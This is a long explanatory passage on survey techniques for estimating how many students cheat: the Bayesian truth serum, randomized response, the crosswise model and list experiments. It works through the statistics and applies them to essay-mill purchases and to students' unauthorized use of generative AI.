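The estimate triples even though the number of confessions stays the same. In the first row, it is lower than the share who confessed. Students have no obvious way of knowing how many essay buyers would admit it in a survey, and they may well overestimate how much their peers cheat, as they seem to with drinking and drug use. Taking the geometric mean does not solve this, because it weights the three estimates equally and there is no theoretical reason to do so.

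In the psychologists' survey, 1.7% of respondents given the truth serum admitted falsifying data, but the formula's combined estimate was 9%. For a few common practices, dividing the admission rate by respondents' guess at the share of offenders who would admit it gave a prevalence slightly above 100%, which the researchers had to cap. So at least for those practices, the psychologists had underestimated how willing their colleagues were to confess.

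The 7.9% estimate for bought essays is therefore less secure than the finding that admissions more than doubled, because the estimate depends on students' guesses about each other. The finding about admissions comes from comparing two groups that differed only in what the researchers had told them about the donations.

### Does the serum make people more honest?

A rise in admissions shows greater honesty only if the extra admissions are true. Some of the early evidence for the serum comes from experiments in which researchers could check this.

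Weaver and Prelec showed people 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and asked which ones they recognized. In one experiment with 133 participants, those whose bonus depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than the control group, but about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid participants ten cents for every item they claimed to know. In another experiment, truth-serum scoring worked better than asking people to sign an oath.

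*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the serum with coin tosses. Almost 4,000 online workers each tossed a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have included about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% and the truth-serum group 47%, so the serum removed a little over half of the shortfall in tails.

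A second experiment, with dice, hints at why. Some participants could see the current score of each answer, while others were told only that an algorithm was judging their honesty. Both groups were more honest than the control group, and seeing the scores did not significantly improve honesty further. It may be enough for people to believe that the researchers can spot a lie. If so, the announcement matters more than the mathematics, and the method could stop working on people who no longer believe it.

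However, tossing tails is not shameful, and a student who has bought an essay is hiding something worse than a lie over one cent. Two later studies applied the serum to opinions, some of them sensitive. Both were registered reports, which means a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results.

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 10 to 50. The researchers predicted that the serum would increase agreement because people would stop hiding unpopular views, but agreement was lower with the serum. The average total was 25.0 in the group on ordinary pay, 23.1 with the serum, and 22.9 with a version that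 paid part of the bonus halfway through to win people's trust.

Neville and Williams suggest that the serum may have backfired. People who know someone will judge their answers may give the ones they think the researchers want, particularly if the bonus is only 50 pence for each half of the survey. Neville and Williams also acknowledge that they may have misjudged some of the statements. For example, many young, educated people might agree without embarrassment that younger workers are usually more productive, then disagree when they stop to think.

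Careless answers could have the same effect. Someone who ticks boxes at random averages about 3 per statement, or 30 in total, which is higher than any group's average. A serum that made people read more carefully would therefore lower the total even if nobody had hidden anything. The survey times support this only weakly, because just one of the two serum groups took longer than the control group, and only in the first half. The result counts against the simple view that the serum makes people confess, but a question about opinions can't show whether the lower or higher figure was true.

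In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to find out which part of the method produces its effect. People in a truth-serum study can earn more than those in an ordinary survey, and they also have to predict how others will answer. The researchers therefore compared four groups. One used the full method, one could earn the same bonus without the truth serum, one made the predictions without any bonus, and one received only the standard fee.

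They found no significant difference between the serum group and the group paid the standard fee, so they did not replicate Schoenegger's earlier result. They did find weak evidence that simply making predictions changes people's answers. Their study could have missed a small effect, and its questions had little to do with cheating. The questions came from experimental philosophy and covered topics such as determinism, the nature of truth and whether torture is permissible.

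Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of this type and judged the evidence that they work to be limited and generally weak.

The Australian result therefore looks plausible but unproven. In its favor, the incentive sharply raised admissions of ghost-writing but made little difference to admissions of file-sharing, which students seem to regard as more acceptable and more common, Curtis told Times Higher Education. The psychologists showed a similar pattern, with larger relative increases for the practices they found harder to defend. A general tendency to tick more boxes would not produce that pattern so easily.

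The higher rate of admissions with the incentive may not be more accurate, because the behavior was rare enough for a few false admissions to matter. If 2% of students admitted it without the incentive and 5% with it, about three in every hundred students who hadn't cheated could account for the whole increase by ticking yes. A student who hears that truthful answers will bring more money for charity might conclude that the researchers are hoping for confessions. The announcement also combined a request for honesty with a reward for it, so comparing the two groups can't show which had the effect.

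A survey could check for false admissions by using invented items, as Weaver and Prelec did. It could ask students whether they had used each of several essay websites, one of which does not exist. If the incentive increased claims to have used the invented site, some of the other additional admissions would probably be false too.

### Sellers' records and markers' judgment

Essay sales leave some evidence of cheating that doesn't depend on students answering a survey honestly. In 2014 the *Sydney Morning Herald* exposed MyMaster, a Sydney business that had sold assignments to hundreds of students at Australian universities. Its records linked named students to particular assignments, and several universities used the exposure to investigate their own students.

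Such records can show that a university has missed cases, but they cover only one seller's customers. Counting the whole market would require records from every mill and freelancer. Financial records are also limited to individual sellers, and they give less detail. A New Zealand court case revealed that the company Assignments4U had taken in about NZ$1.1 million over five years. That would be around 1,100 assignments a year at an assumed price of NZ$200 each, or 2,200 at NZ$100. The revenue doesn't show how many students placed the orders or how many of them handed in what they bought.

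Websites where students post questions provide a more continuous record. Thomas Lancaster, the Imperial College specialist, and a colleague counted requests in five science and engineering subjects on Chegg, a site that offers answers from experts. There were nearly three times as many from April to August 2020, when the pandemic had moved exams online, as in the same months of 2019. Because the site and the subjects stayed the same, this is better evidence of a change than the pooled surveys. But some students wanted help with ordinary homework, and one student could post many requests.

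Another approach is to test how often markers notice bought work. Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith, of Deakin University in Australia, paid seven markers to review the same 20 psychology assignments, including six the researchers had bought from essay mills. The markers identified the bought work 62% of the time and correctly passed the students' own work 96% of the time.

The markers did much better than the mills' advertising would suggest, but they knew to look for bought essays, and nearly a third of the essays they marked were bought. In ordinary marking, fewer essays are bought and markers are less often suspicious. Suppose 20 of 1,000 assignments are bought. Markers as accurate as these would flag about 12 of them, along with some 39 of the 980 honest ones. Counting the flags would put the rate at 5% instead of 2%, and three-quarters of the flagged students would be innocent.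 A university that knew both error rates could correct the total, but it still wouldn't know which students had cheated. The experiment had only seven markers and covered one subject, so it is too small to supply error rates for anyone else.

### What carries over to AI

The essay-mill surveys give particular reason for caution about trends. Comparing a 2024 survey of AI cheating in one country with a 2026 survey in another could easily suggest a rise where none exists, especially if one asks about "using AI to write an assignment" and the other about "submitting AI text as your own". To find out whether AI cheating is growing, researchers need to ask similar students at the same institutions the same question each time.

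The truth serum is likely to increase admissions of AI misuse less than it appeared to increase admissions of ghost-writing. It had little effect on admissions of file-sharing, which students found more acceptable, and many students who use AI in forbidden ways don't think it's wrong. It might still help with acts that most students condemn, such as having a chatbot answer questions during an exam. False admissions should also distort estimates of common kinds of AI misuse less than they did estimates of essay buying, which was rarer.

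Price makes a large difference to how often people cheat. An essay mill charges for every piece of work, and some students can't pay at all. A researcher in Nigeria attributed the low share of students who admitted buying from paper mills, about 8%, partly to how few people there had the credit card they would need. A chatbot costs little or nothing and answers within seconds, so a student who would have bought one essay in a crisis can use it for every assignment. Asking students whether they had ever cheated was reasonable when cheating was expensive, but now that it can be free, the question misses most of the variation in how often they do it.

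Sellers' records are also much less useful for measuring cheating with AI. An invoice from an essay mill is strong evidence that a student meant to cheat, whereas a chatbot subscription is consistent with permitted use, and a free account leaves no payment record. AI companies may hold the conversations, which contain far more detail than an invoice. But a request for an essay on the French Revolution doesn't show whether the person was a student or handed the essay in.

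Students buy essays deliberately, and nearly all of them know that it is misconduct. Essay-mill researchers could therefore treat a truthful "yes" as an admission of cheating. But rules on AI use differ between courses, so a survey would need to ask students what they did and in which course, and the researchers would then look up what that course allowed.

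## Randomized response: letting chance cover the answer

The Bayesian truth serum gives students a reason to admit that they cheated, but anyone who gets hold of the form can read the admission. An indirect question lets researchers estimate the rate of cheating in a group without learning whether any one person cheated. Randomized response is an indirect question in which a random device, such as a spinner or a die, partly decides what each person says.

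### Warner's spinner

Warner proposed the method in *Randomized Response* (1965) for interviews in which people refuse to answer or answer falsely, for instance because they fear the interviewer will think them bigoted. Suppose a university wants to know how many of its students misused AI this year. Each student gets a spinner that points to "misused AI" with probability *p* and to "did not misuse AI" with probability 1 − *p*. The student spins it out of the interviewer's sight, then says "yes" if it points to the description that fits them and "no" if it doesn't. A "yes" can therefore come from a student who misused AI or from one who didn't.

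Some surveys use two opposite questions instead, and the spinner decides which one the respondent answers. The mathematics is the same. *Do they really wash their hands?*, a study of hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the example of asking either whether someone has ever used a cheat sheet during an exam or whether they have never used one.

Although a single answer reveals little, the answers of the whole group reveal the rate, because the researchers know *p*. Let *q* be the prevalence. Students who misused AI say "yes" with probability *p*, and the others say "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, so:

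yes rate = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Solving for *q* gives the estimate:

*q* = (yes rate − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.75 and 35% of 500 students say "yes", the estimate is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%. That would mean 100 students misused AI. About 75 of them would see the spinner stop at "misused AI" and say "yes". Of the 400 who didn't misuse AI, about 100 would see it stop at "did not misuse AI" and also say "yes". The total is 175 out of 500, or 35%.

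The spinner does not protect students completely. Of the 175 who say "yes", 75 (43%) misused AI, compared with 20% of all students and about 8% of those who say "no". No disciplinary panel could convict anyone on that basis, but a "yes" still looks worse than a "no".

The researchers choose how much protection to give by setting *p*. At *p* = 1, the method is a direct question. At *p* = 0.5, half of the students say "yes" whatever the prevalence, so the answers contain no information about it. Warner wrote that as *p* falls from 1 towards 0.5, the burden of cooperating passes from the respondent to the interviewer, who has to question more people to get the same precision.

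### The price of privacy

The variance of Warner's estimate, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

variance = *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*(2*p* − 1)²)

The first part is the sampling error from questioning *n* people instead of everyone, and the second comes from the spinner. For 500 students with *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.75, the parts are 0.00032 and 0.0015, so the standard error is √0.00182, or about 4.3 percentage points. A direct question, answered honestly, would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% interval is therefore 11% to 29% instead of 16% to 24%, and the university would need to survey about 2,840 students to get the narrower interval with the spinner. If the behavior is rare, nearly all of the error comes from the spinner.

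The spinner is useful only if some people would answer a direct question dishonestly, so Warner compared the two methods by their mean square error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose 20% of students misused AI, and all of them answer honestly with the spinner, but one in five deny it when asked directly. The direct question then gives 16% on average, four points too low, and with 500 respondents the two methods are about equally accurate. If half of the misusers deny it, the direct question is ten points too low on average and the spinner is much more accurate.

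Larger samples favor the spinner because they reduce chance error but not bias. With 5,000 students, the spinner is more accurate than the direct question once about one misuser in sixteen denies misuse. Warner gave a similar example, in which 60% of the population belongs to the sensitive group and a tenth of its members deny belonging. With *p* = 0.6, the spinner estimate's mean square error is 1.62 times the direct question's with 1,000 respondents, but 0.84 times with 2,000.

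All of these comparisons assume that people tell the truth once the spinner protects them. Warner thought they would be more willing to cooperate because they would have to reveal less, but he acknowledged that only experiments could show how willing.

### Dice and forced answers

Many later surveys use a forced-response design. The respondent privately rolls a die, says "yes" after a 1 and "no" after a 6, and answers the sensitive question truthfully after any other number. If 20% of students misused AI, the yes rate should be 1/6 + (4/6 × 0.2), or 30%. To recover the prevalence, the researchers subtract the forced "yes" answers and divide by the share of people who had to answer truthfully:

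*q* = (0.30 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 0.20

With 500 students the standard error is 3.1 points, lower than the spinner's 4.3 points, but only because this die protects students less. About 56% of the students who say "yes" misused AI, compared with 43% for the spinner. The die is mathematically identical to a spinner with *p* = 5/6, because in both cases a student who misused AI says "yes" five times out of six, and one who didn't says it once in six.

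A fact about the participant can replace a physical random device. *Randomized response*, by the German bioethics center DRZE, describes a doping survey in which participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to say "yes" whatever the truth was. The researchers knew what share of people are born in those months, but not when any participant's mother was born. As DRZE describes it, the rule forces only "yes" answers. If a design never forces a "no", anyone who follows the instructions and says "no" must be innocent, which makes "no" especially attractive to people who want to avoid suspicion. Forcing some "no" answers as well reduces this problem.

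Randomized response doesn't remove the incentive to lie, though, because "no" is still the safer answer. Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann (2016), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, explain that even innocent people may refuse to say "yes" when the procedure requires it. It can feel like lying, and they may worry about being accused of something they didn't do.

These refusals pull the estimate down. If 10% of students say "no" whatever the die shows, the yes rate in the example falls from 30% to 27%. The researchers still subtract the full one-sixth for forced answers, so their estimate falls from 20% to 15.5%. An innocent student who rolls a 1 and says "no" lowers it exactly as much as a guilty student who lies. The effect is worst when the behavior is rare:

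| Students who say "no" whatever the die shows | Estimate when the true rate is 20% | Estimate when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 15.5% | −0.7% |
| 20% | 11% | −3.4% |
| 30% | 6.5% | −6.1% |

A negative estimate is at least a sign that people have not followed the instructions, but an estimate of 11% looks reasonable even when the true rate is 20%.

### The crosswise model

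In the crosswise model, which dates from 2008, the respondent reads a sensitive question and a harmless one together and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. This method needs neither a die nor forced answers. The harmless question must be unrelated to the sensitive one, and the researchers must know how often people would answer "yes" to it. A typical choice is "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?", to which about one person in six would say "yes".

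| | Mother's birthday in January or February | Mother's birthday in another month |
|---|---|---|
| Misused AI | Same | Different |
| Did not misuse AI | Different | Same |

If 20% of students misused AI, the share who say "different" is (0.2 × 5/6) + (0.8 × 1/6), or 30%. This equals the share who say "yes" with the die, so the same calculation gives an estimate of 20%, again with a standard error of 3.1 points.

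The question feels different to respondents because nobody has to say anything false and neither answer sounds like a confession. With this harmless question, "same" is the safer answer, because 56% of the students who say "different" misused AI. But Höglinger and colleagues note that respondents would need a thorough grasp of probability to work that out.

Confused respondents are a bigger danger. People who answer at random push a crosswise estimate towards 50%, which is upwards for most kinds of cheating. If 10% of students answered at random, a true rate of 20% would appear as 23%, and a true rate of 2% as almost 7%. Tests that compared answers with known behavior have since found that some people appear to admit things they didn't do under this design.

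An extended version of the model can detect some careless answers. It randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives one a harmless question to which one person in six would say "yes", and the other a question to which five in six would. If everyone follows the instructions, both groups should give the same estimate apart from chance error. Suppose the true rate is 20% and 10% of respondents always tick "same" without reading. The first group's estimate would be 15.5% and the second's 30.5%, a gap that would reveal the problem. If the same 10% ticked at random instead, both groups would give 23%, so the check would not detect the careless answers.

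*Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) adds a device designed to make evasive answers virtually impossible. The team developed it with doping among elite athletes in mind and tried it on a total of more than 6,000 respondents in three online studies.

### What the designs find about student cheating

Early results for randomized response were encouraging. A 1987 study of cheating by university students compared it with anonymous questionnaires, which gave estimates 39% to 83% lower. For example, if the randomized response estimate for some form of cheating were 30%, the questionnaire estimate would be between 5% and 18%. The study also found that students with lower grades tended to cheat more. Researchers can study such patterns by comparing the yes rates of groups with different grades, without knowing which students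 cheated.

The 1987 result fits the broader record from paper surveys and face-to-face interviews. Höglinger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 such studies in which randomized response produced higher estimates on average than direct questions. But *Controlling social desirability bias* notes that the method made no significant difference in some studies, and in others gave estimates that were lower than those from direct questions or even negative.

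Online surveys have been a particular problem, and student surveys of AI use are now often online. Höglinger and colleagues tested several designs on students at the University of Bern and ETH Zurich. In spring 2011 they invited all 19,410 bachelor's and master's students, and 6,037 gave usable answers. They randomly assigned these students to six groups of about 1,000 and asked each group the same five questions about misconduct, with one group answering directly.

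Two groups used forced response. In one, students spun a wheel on the screen, which they might reasonably suspect the researchers could track. The other used a method nobody could track, in which students silently chose one of twelve numbered fields, clicked a button that revealed an instruction in every field, and followed the instruction in the field they had chosen.

Students in another group thought of an acquaintance's house number. They answered the sensitive question if the number began with 1, 2, 3 or 4, and otherwise answered a harmless question, such as whether their mother's birthday was in the first half of the year. About 70% of house numbers begin with one of these digits, because low first digits are more common than high ones. People tend to underestimate this share, so they may feel better protected than they are. The last two groups used the crosswise model, one with a harmless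 question and the other with a random "yes" or "no" hidden in twelve fields.

The estimated shares of students who had ever done each thing were as follows:

| Behavior | Direct question | Forced response, wheel | Forced response, hidden fields | House number | Crosswise, harmless question | Crosswise, hidden fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from others in an exam | 18% | 23% | 19% | 17% | 30% | 25% |
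| Used crib notes in an exam | 9% | 11% | 14% | 13% | 18% | 11% |
| Took prescription drugs to do better in an exam | 3% | −1% | −2% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Plagiarized a passage in a paper | 3% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Handed in someone else's paper | 2% | 0% | −4% | 2% | 6% | 0% |

Forced response did badly. Only two of its ten estimates were significantly higher than the direct ones. Three were significantly lower, and all three were negative, which is impossible for a rate. Warner had thought such results unlikely in large samples, but his calculation assumed that people would follow the instructions.

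The estimate of −4% for handing in someone else's paper gives a rough idea of how many students didn't follow the instructions. In the version the researchers illustrate, students had to tick "yes" on two of the twelve fields and "no" on one. If the true rate was the 1.5% that students admitted directly, about a quarter of the group would have had to tick "no" regardless of the field to produce this estimate. Chance error makes that figure uncertain, but a handful of students could not explain the result. Using an untrackable device didn't prevent this, which suggests that students' reluctance to tick a false "yes" mattered more than their fear of surveillance.

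The crosswise model with a harmless question gave higher estimates than the direct question for all five behaviors, and the difference was statistically significant for the three exam behaviors. On the usual assumption that people may hide misconduct but never invent it, the higher estimates are more accurate. The crosswise estimates are also closer to the students' guesses about their peers, which averaged 23% for copying in an exam, 19% for using crib notes and 13% for taking drugs. But students often overestimate how much their peers misbehave, so this agreement is weak evidence for the crosswise estimates.

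The hidden-fields version of the crosswise model is a reason for doubt. It uses the same logic but gave a drug-taking estimate of 5% instead of 15%. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and at least one estimate must be wrong. If the device alone can triple an estimate, we can't tell from a survey that uses only one device how much of its result comes from the students' behavior.

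Students' reactions to the special techniques may explain some of the trouble. Only 57% to 66% said they understood how their technique protected them. The median student took two to three minutes to read the instructions and answer the five questions, compared with about half a minute for direct questions. Fewer students trusted the survey's anonymity with a special technique (69% to 77%) than with direct questions (81%). Höglinger and colleagues suggest that the elaborate protection made students worry about a danger they hadn't considered. Even so, compared with students questioned directly, students in most of the special-technique groups correctly thought it less likely that someone could work out from the survey what a participant had done.

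### Correcting for people who ignore the instructions

Researchers can try to estimate how many people ignore an instruction to say "yes" by varying how often the device gives it. Suppose it tells 10% of one random half of the respondents to say "yes" and 30% of the other half, while the share told to answer truthfully is the same in both halves. If everyone complies, the two "yes" rates should differ by 20 percentage points. If they differ by only 18, about a tenth of the respondents are saying "no" regardless of their instructions, and the researchers can adjust their estimate of misuse. This assumes that people are equally likely to comply in both halves.

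In an earlier analysis of the Swiss survey, *Asking Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2012) tried a correction of this kind. It raised the combined randomized-response estimate for taking drugs from 0.6% to 16.7%, close to the higher crosswise figure, but the standard error rose from 1.0 to 5.6 points. The estimated share of students who ignored the instructions ranged from −10% for copying to 89% for drugs, with standard errors of more than 30 points. The correction relies on differences between students in the share of forced answers, and the survey had varied that share only slightly. The 2016 paper left the correction out.

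The crosswise model has attracted more interest since then, partly because it doesn't force anyone to give a false answer. According to *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*, it has produced significantly higher estimates than direct questions for plagiarism, tax evasion, steroid use among bodybuilders, and crossing the street on a red light in front of children. As with the Swiss results, the higher estimates can come from confusion as well as honesty. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, later checked people's answers against their actual cheating in dice games and found that forced response did not reduce misreporting.

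### Unauthorized AI use in exams

In *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 students from three faculties at a large European university, using randomized response to estimate what share had used AI tools without authorization in exams.

Randomized response suits exams better than coursework. Students risk serious penalties for cheating on exams, so they have a strong reason to want their answers protected, and they are more likely to know that AI is forbidden. The question still has to specify AI use without permission, since some courses allow AI even in exams.

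A sample of about 500 limits the precision of any version of the method. If 5% of students had used AI without permission in an exam, a forced-response survey with the die described above would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 10%. Warner's spinner with *p* = 0.75 would have a standard error of 4 points. Such a survey could distinguish a university where 5% of students cheat this way from one where 30% do, but it could not reliably detect a rise from 5% to 8%. Comparisons between three faculties would be even less precise.

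Respondents' mistakes could matter as much as sample size. If the true rate were 5%, a forced-response survey in which a tenth of students always said "no" would give an estimate of 2% on average. A crosswise survey in which a tenth answered at random would give 9.5%. Two careful surveys of the same students could therefore differ almost fivefold, even if all the other students answered truthfully.

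## List experiments and the AI cheating they estimate

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. Respondents see a list of statements and report how many are true of them, without saying which. A random half see only harmless statements, while the other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I used AI to cheat this year." Any difference between the two groups' average counts should come from the sensitive statement.

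The list experiment dates from 1984. It needs no die, spinner or birthday, so it is easier to use online than randomized response. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) gives this as one reason to prefer it, along with earlier evidence that people trust lists more and don't always follow the instructions from a random device.

### From counts to a rate

Imagine that 1,000 students take part at a university where 20% misused AI this year. The 500 in the control group see four harmless statements and report that 1.8 of them are true, on average. About 100 of the 500 who see the longer list have misused AI, and each of them adds one to their count. The average in this group is therefore 1.8 + 100/500, or 2.0. The difference between the averages is 0.2, which gives a prevalence of 20%.

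Let *W* be the number of harmless statements that are true of a student, and let *X* be 1 if the student misused AI and 0 otherwise. The control group reports *W* and the other group reports *W* + *X*. If *W* has the same average in both groups, subtracting the control group's average answer from the other group's gives the average of *X*, which is the share of students who misused AI. Nobody can work out *X* for one student, because someone who answers 3 may have misused AI and matched two harmless statements, or may have matched three harmless statements, such as having a part-time job, a bicycle and a sister.

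This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because people differ a lot in how many harmless statements are true of them. The standard error of the estimate is √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀), where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the standard deviations of the counts in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the group sizes. In a Vietnamese survey with four harmless statements, the standard deviations were about 1.09 and 0.98. With 500 students split evenly, that gives a standard error of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a forced-response die and 1.8 for a direct question answered honestly. An estimate of 20% would have a 95% interval from about 2% to 38%. Matching the precision of the direct question would take more than 13,000 students.

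Researchers can reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person, such as "I live with my parents" and "I live in a university residence," so that most people's counts are close to the average. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, credit this advice to Adam Glynn, who has written on list design. Taken too far, the approach would stop protecting respondents. If exactly two harmless statements were true of everyone, a count of three would reveal that the sensitive statement was true as well.

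### Honest and accurate counts

The calculation assumes that people are randomly assigned to see the longer list, that those who have done the sensitive thing include it in their count, and that seeing the sensitive statement doesn't change how anyone counts the others.

Researchers call a violation of the last assumption a design effect. Innocent students can cause one if they see cheating on the list and report a lower number to avoid suspicion. If one in ten students with the longer list reports one statement too few, the estimate falls by ten percentage points, whether or not those students cheated.

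Researchers can partly test for this. An extra statement can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged, so the share of people who report, say, two or fewer should never be higher with the longer list, apart from chance. Nguyen and Goto found no such increase in the Vietnamese survey. For example, 67% of the students whose list included a statement about past cheating reported two or fewer, compared with 77% of the control group. But the test detects only large distortions. If a few cheats left the statement out of their count, the answers would still pass and the estimate would be a little too low.

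The list gives some students no protection. If all four harmless statements are true of a student who has also cheated, the correct answer is 5, which reveals the cheating. If the student answers 4 instead, the result is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect can occur when none of the harmless statements is true of a student who has cheated. An answer of 1 may feel like an admission, particularly if the harmless statements are all unlikely, so the student answers 0. Both effects lower the estimate of cheating.

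To prevent ceiling and floor effects, Nguyen and Goto included one harmless statement that they expected most students to accept and one that they expected most to reject. They concluded that neither effect had occurred, because fewer than 9% of the answers in any group were at either end of the scale. Such low percentages don't rule the effects out, but they limit how much the effects could bias the estimate. In the control group, 4.8% of students said all four harmless statements were true. In the group asked about past cheating, 2.1% answered 5. Even if all the others with four true statements had cheated and hidden it, the estimate would be only about 2.7 percentage points too low.

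Careless answers can push the estimate in the other direction. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 average 2, and people who pick one from 0 to 5 average 2.5. The difference is 0.5, the same as if half of them had cheated, so careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as they do in the crosswise model.

### Getting more from each respondent

In a double-list experiment, everyone answers two lists. Half the respondents see the sensitive statement on the first list and half on the second, so each half acts as the control group for the other. The researchers then average the two estimates. If the chance errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the variance halves, as it would with twice as many respondents. A standard error of 6.5 points would fall to 4.6. The researchers can also check the two estimates against each other, since they should differ only by chance. *Understanding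 Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* describes using double lists to gain precision.

Aronow and colleagues proposed combining the list with a direct question. Some people admit the behavior when asked outright, and if nobody confesses falsely, the researchers already know the truth about them. They need the list only for people who say no. The combined estimate is:

prevalence = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

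Here *a* is the share who admit the behavior directly, and *d* is the difference in average counts among those who deny it. At the university where 20% misused AI, suppose half of the misusers admit it. Then *a* is 10%. Of the 900 students who say no, 100 have misused AI, so *d* should be about 0.11, and the combined estimate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11, or 20%.

Aronow and colleagues tried this on 1,014 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, using both sensitive and non-sensitive questions about opinions and habits. The combined method reduced the sampling variance by 52% to 67% when at least 44% of people said yes when asked directly, but by only 14% to 20% when about 10% did. The share of students who admit cheating with AI is usually close to that 10%. At that level, the method would cut a standard error of 6.5 points to about 5.9, which helps but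 still leaves a wide interval.

Asking both questions also tests the list itself. People who openly say yes should all count the statement when it appears on their list, so among them the difference in average counts should be 1. It was 0.70 among people who said they watched CNN, when the direct question came first, and 0.79 among people who said they valued public transportation in a neighborhood. Both shortfalls were statistically significant. Eight of the ten differences in the experiment were below 1, although most were within chance error. Few people are ashamed of watching CNN, so miscounting is a more likely cause than concealment. A list about cheating could miss some cases in the same way.

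The order of the questions also matters. When the lists came first, people who had just seen CNN on their list were 13 percentage points more likely to say they watched it when asked directly than people who hadn't. A repeat of the experiment found the same effect. Aronow and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing whether the list or the direct question comes first. They also advise against asking the direct question when a truthful yes could endanger the respondent.

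### The gap between the list and the direct question

Nguyen and Goto surveyed students at Thai Nguyen University in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. Four of the university's nine schools agreed to take part and sent their students the invitation. These schools remind students every semester that cheating, including with AI, can mean failing the course and, for repeat offenders, expulsion. Because the invitation came from the schools that punish cheating, students had good reason to be careful about what they admitted.

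Nguyen and Goto randomly assigned the 1,386 students to three groups. All of them saw four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark or planning to take summer courses. The control group saw only these. A second group also saw a statement that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT, and a third saw one that they intended to. The average number of statements that students said applied to them was 1.821 in the control group and 2.058 in the group asked about past cheating. The difference gives an estimated cheating rate of 23.7%, with a standard error of 6.8 points and a 95% interval from about 10% to 37%. When Nguyen and Goto then asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted having cheated. The list estimate is about two and a half times as high, which they round up to "almost threefold."

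Newton (2025), *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted this design for British undergraduates in their second year or above. He recruited them in August 2024 through Prolific, a paid research website. The sensitive statement was that the student had used AI to cheat on a university assessment within the past year. The list experiment estimated that 21.9% had done so, with a standard error of 6.5 points and a 95% interval of about 9% to 35%. Of the students he asked directly, 8.9% said they had cheated.

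The uncertainty about each gap comes almost entirely from the list:

| Behavior | Direct question | List | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: has cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14.0 | 0.3 to 27.7 |
| Vietnam: intends to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | −0.9 | −15 to 13 |
| Britain: cheated with AI in the last 12 months | 8.9% | 21.9% | 13.1 | 0.2 to 25.9 |

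A gap passes the usual significance test if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The British gap's standard error is √(6.48² + 1.05²), or 6.6 points, which makes the ratio 1.99. If two of the 640 students with the longer list had each reported one statement fewer, the gap would have failed the test. The ratio for the Vietnamese gap is 2.0. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted the list estimate for students' age, gender, school and other characteristics, it fell to 20.4%. They describe the adjusted results as strongly consistent with the original ones, but the adjusted gap would be about 11 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and would not be significant.

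The two surveys are more persuasive together, because chance alone would rarely produce their average gap of 13.5 points, which has a standard error of 4.8. The true gap could still be much smaller. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviews 30 years of list experiments. A summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, gives the usual effect of this bias as under 10 points and sometimes negligible. If the true gap were 10 points, a survey with a standard error of 7 would find a significant gap only about 30% of the time, and only when chance had raised the estimate to about 14 or more. A survey of around 3,400 students would detect a 10-point gap 80% of the time. If other researchers ran small list experiments on AI cheating, found no gap and never published, the average of the two published ones is too high.

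The Vietnamese answers about intention suggest that carelessness doesn't explain the high list estimate for past cheating. If it did, the list estimate for intention should have been too high as well, but it matched the direct answers. Also, only 2.1% of the students asked about past cheating answered 5. If careless students spread their answers evenly over the six possible numbers, no more than about 13% of students can have been careless. That would raise a true rate of 9.6% to an estimate of about 15%, well short of the list estimate of 23.7%.

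Concealment fits the pattern better. Students can be expelled for cheating but not for planning to cheat, so they have less reason to hide an intention. More than twice as many students openly said they intended to cheat as said they had cheated. Still, the interval runs from −15 to 13 points, so the survey could have missed a fair amount of concealment about intentions too.

### How the British survey formed its groups

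Newton did not assign each student to a group at random. He opened one version of the survey on Prolific, let about 100 people take it, screened out those who had failed the attention checks, then closed it and opened the other version to people who hadn't yet taken part. Each batch usually took a few hours. He did this to keep the timing similar and the allocation close to random, but it works only if students online one afternoon are much like those online the next morning.

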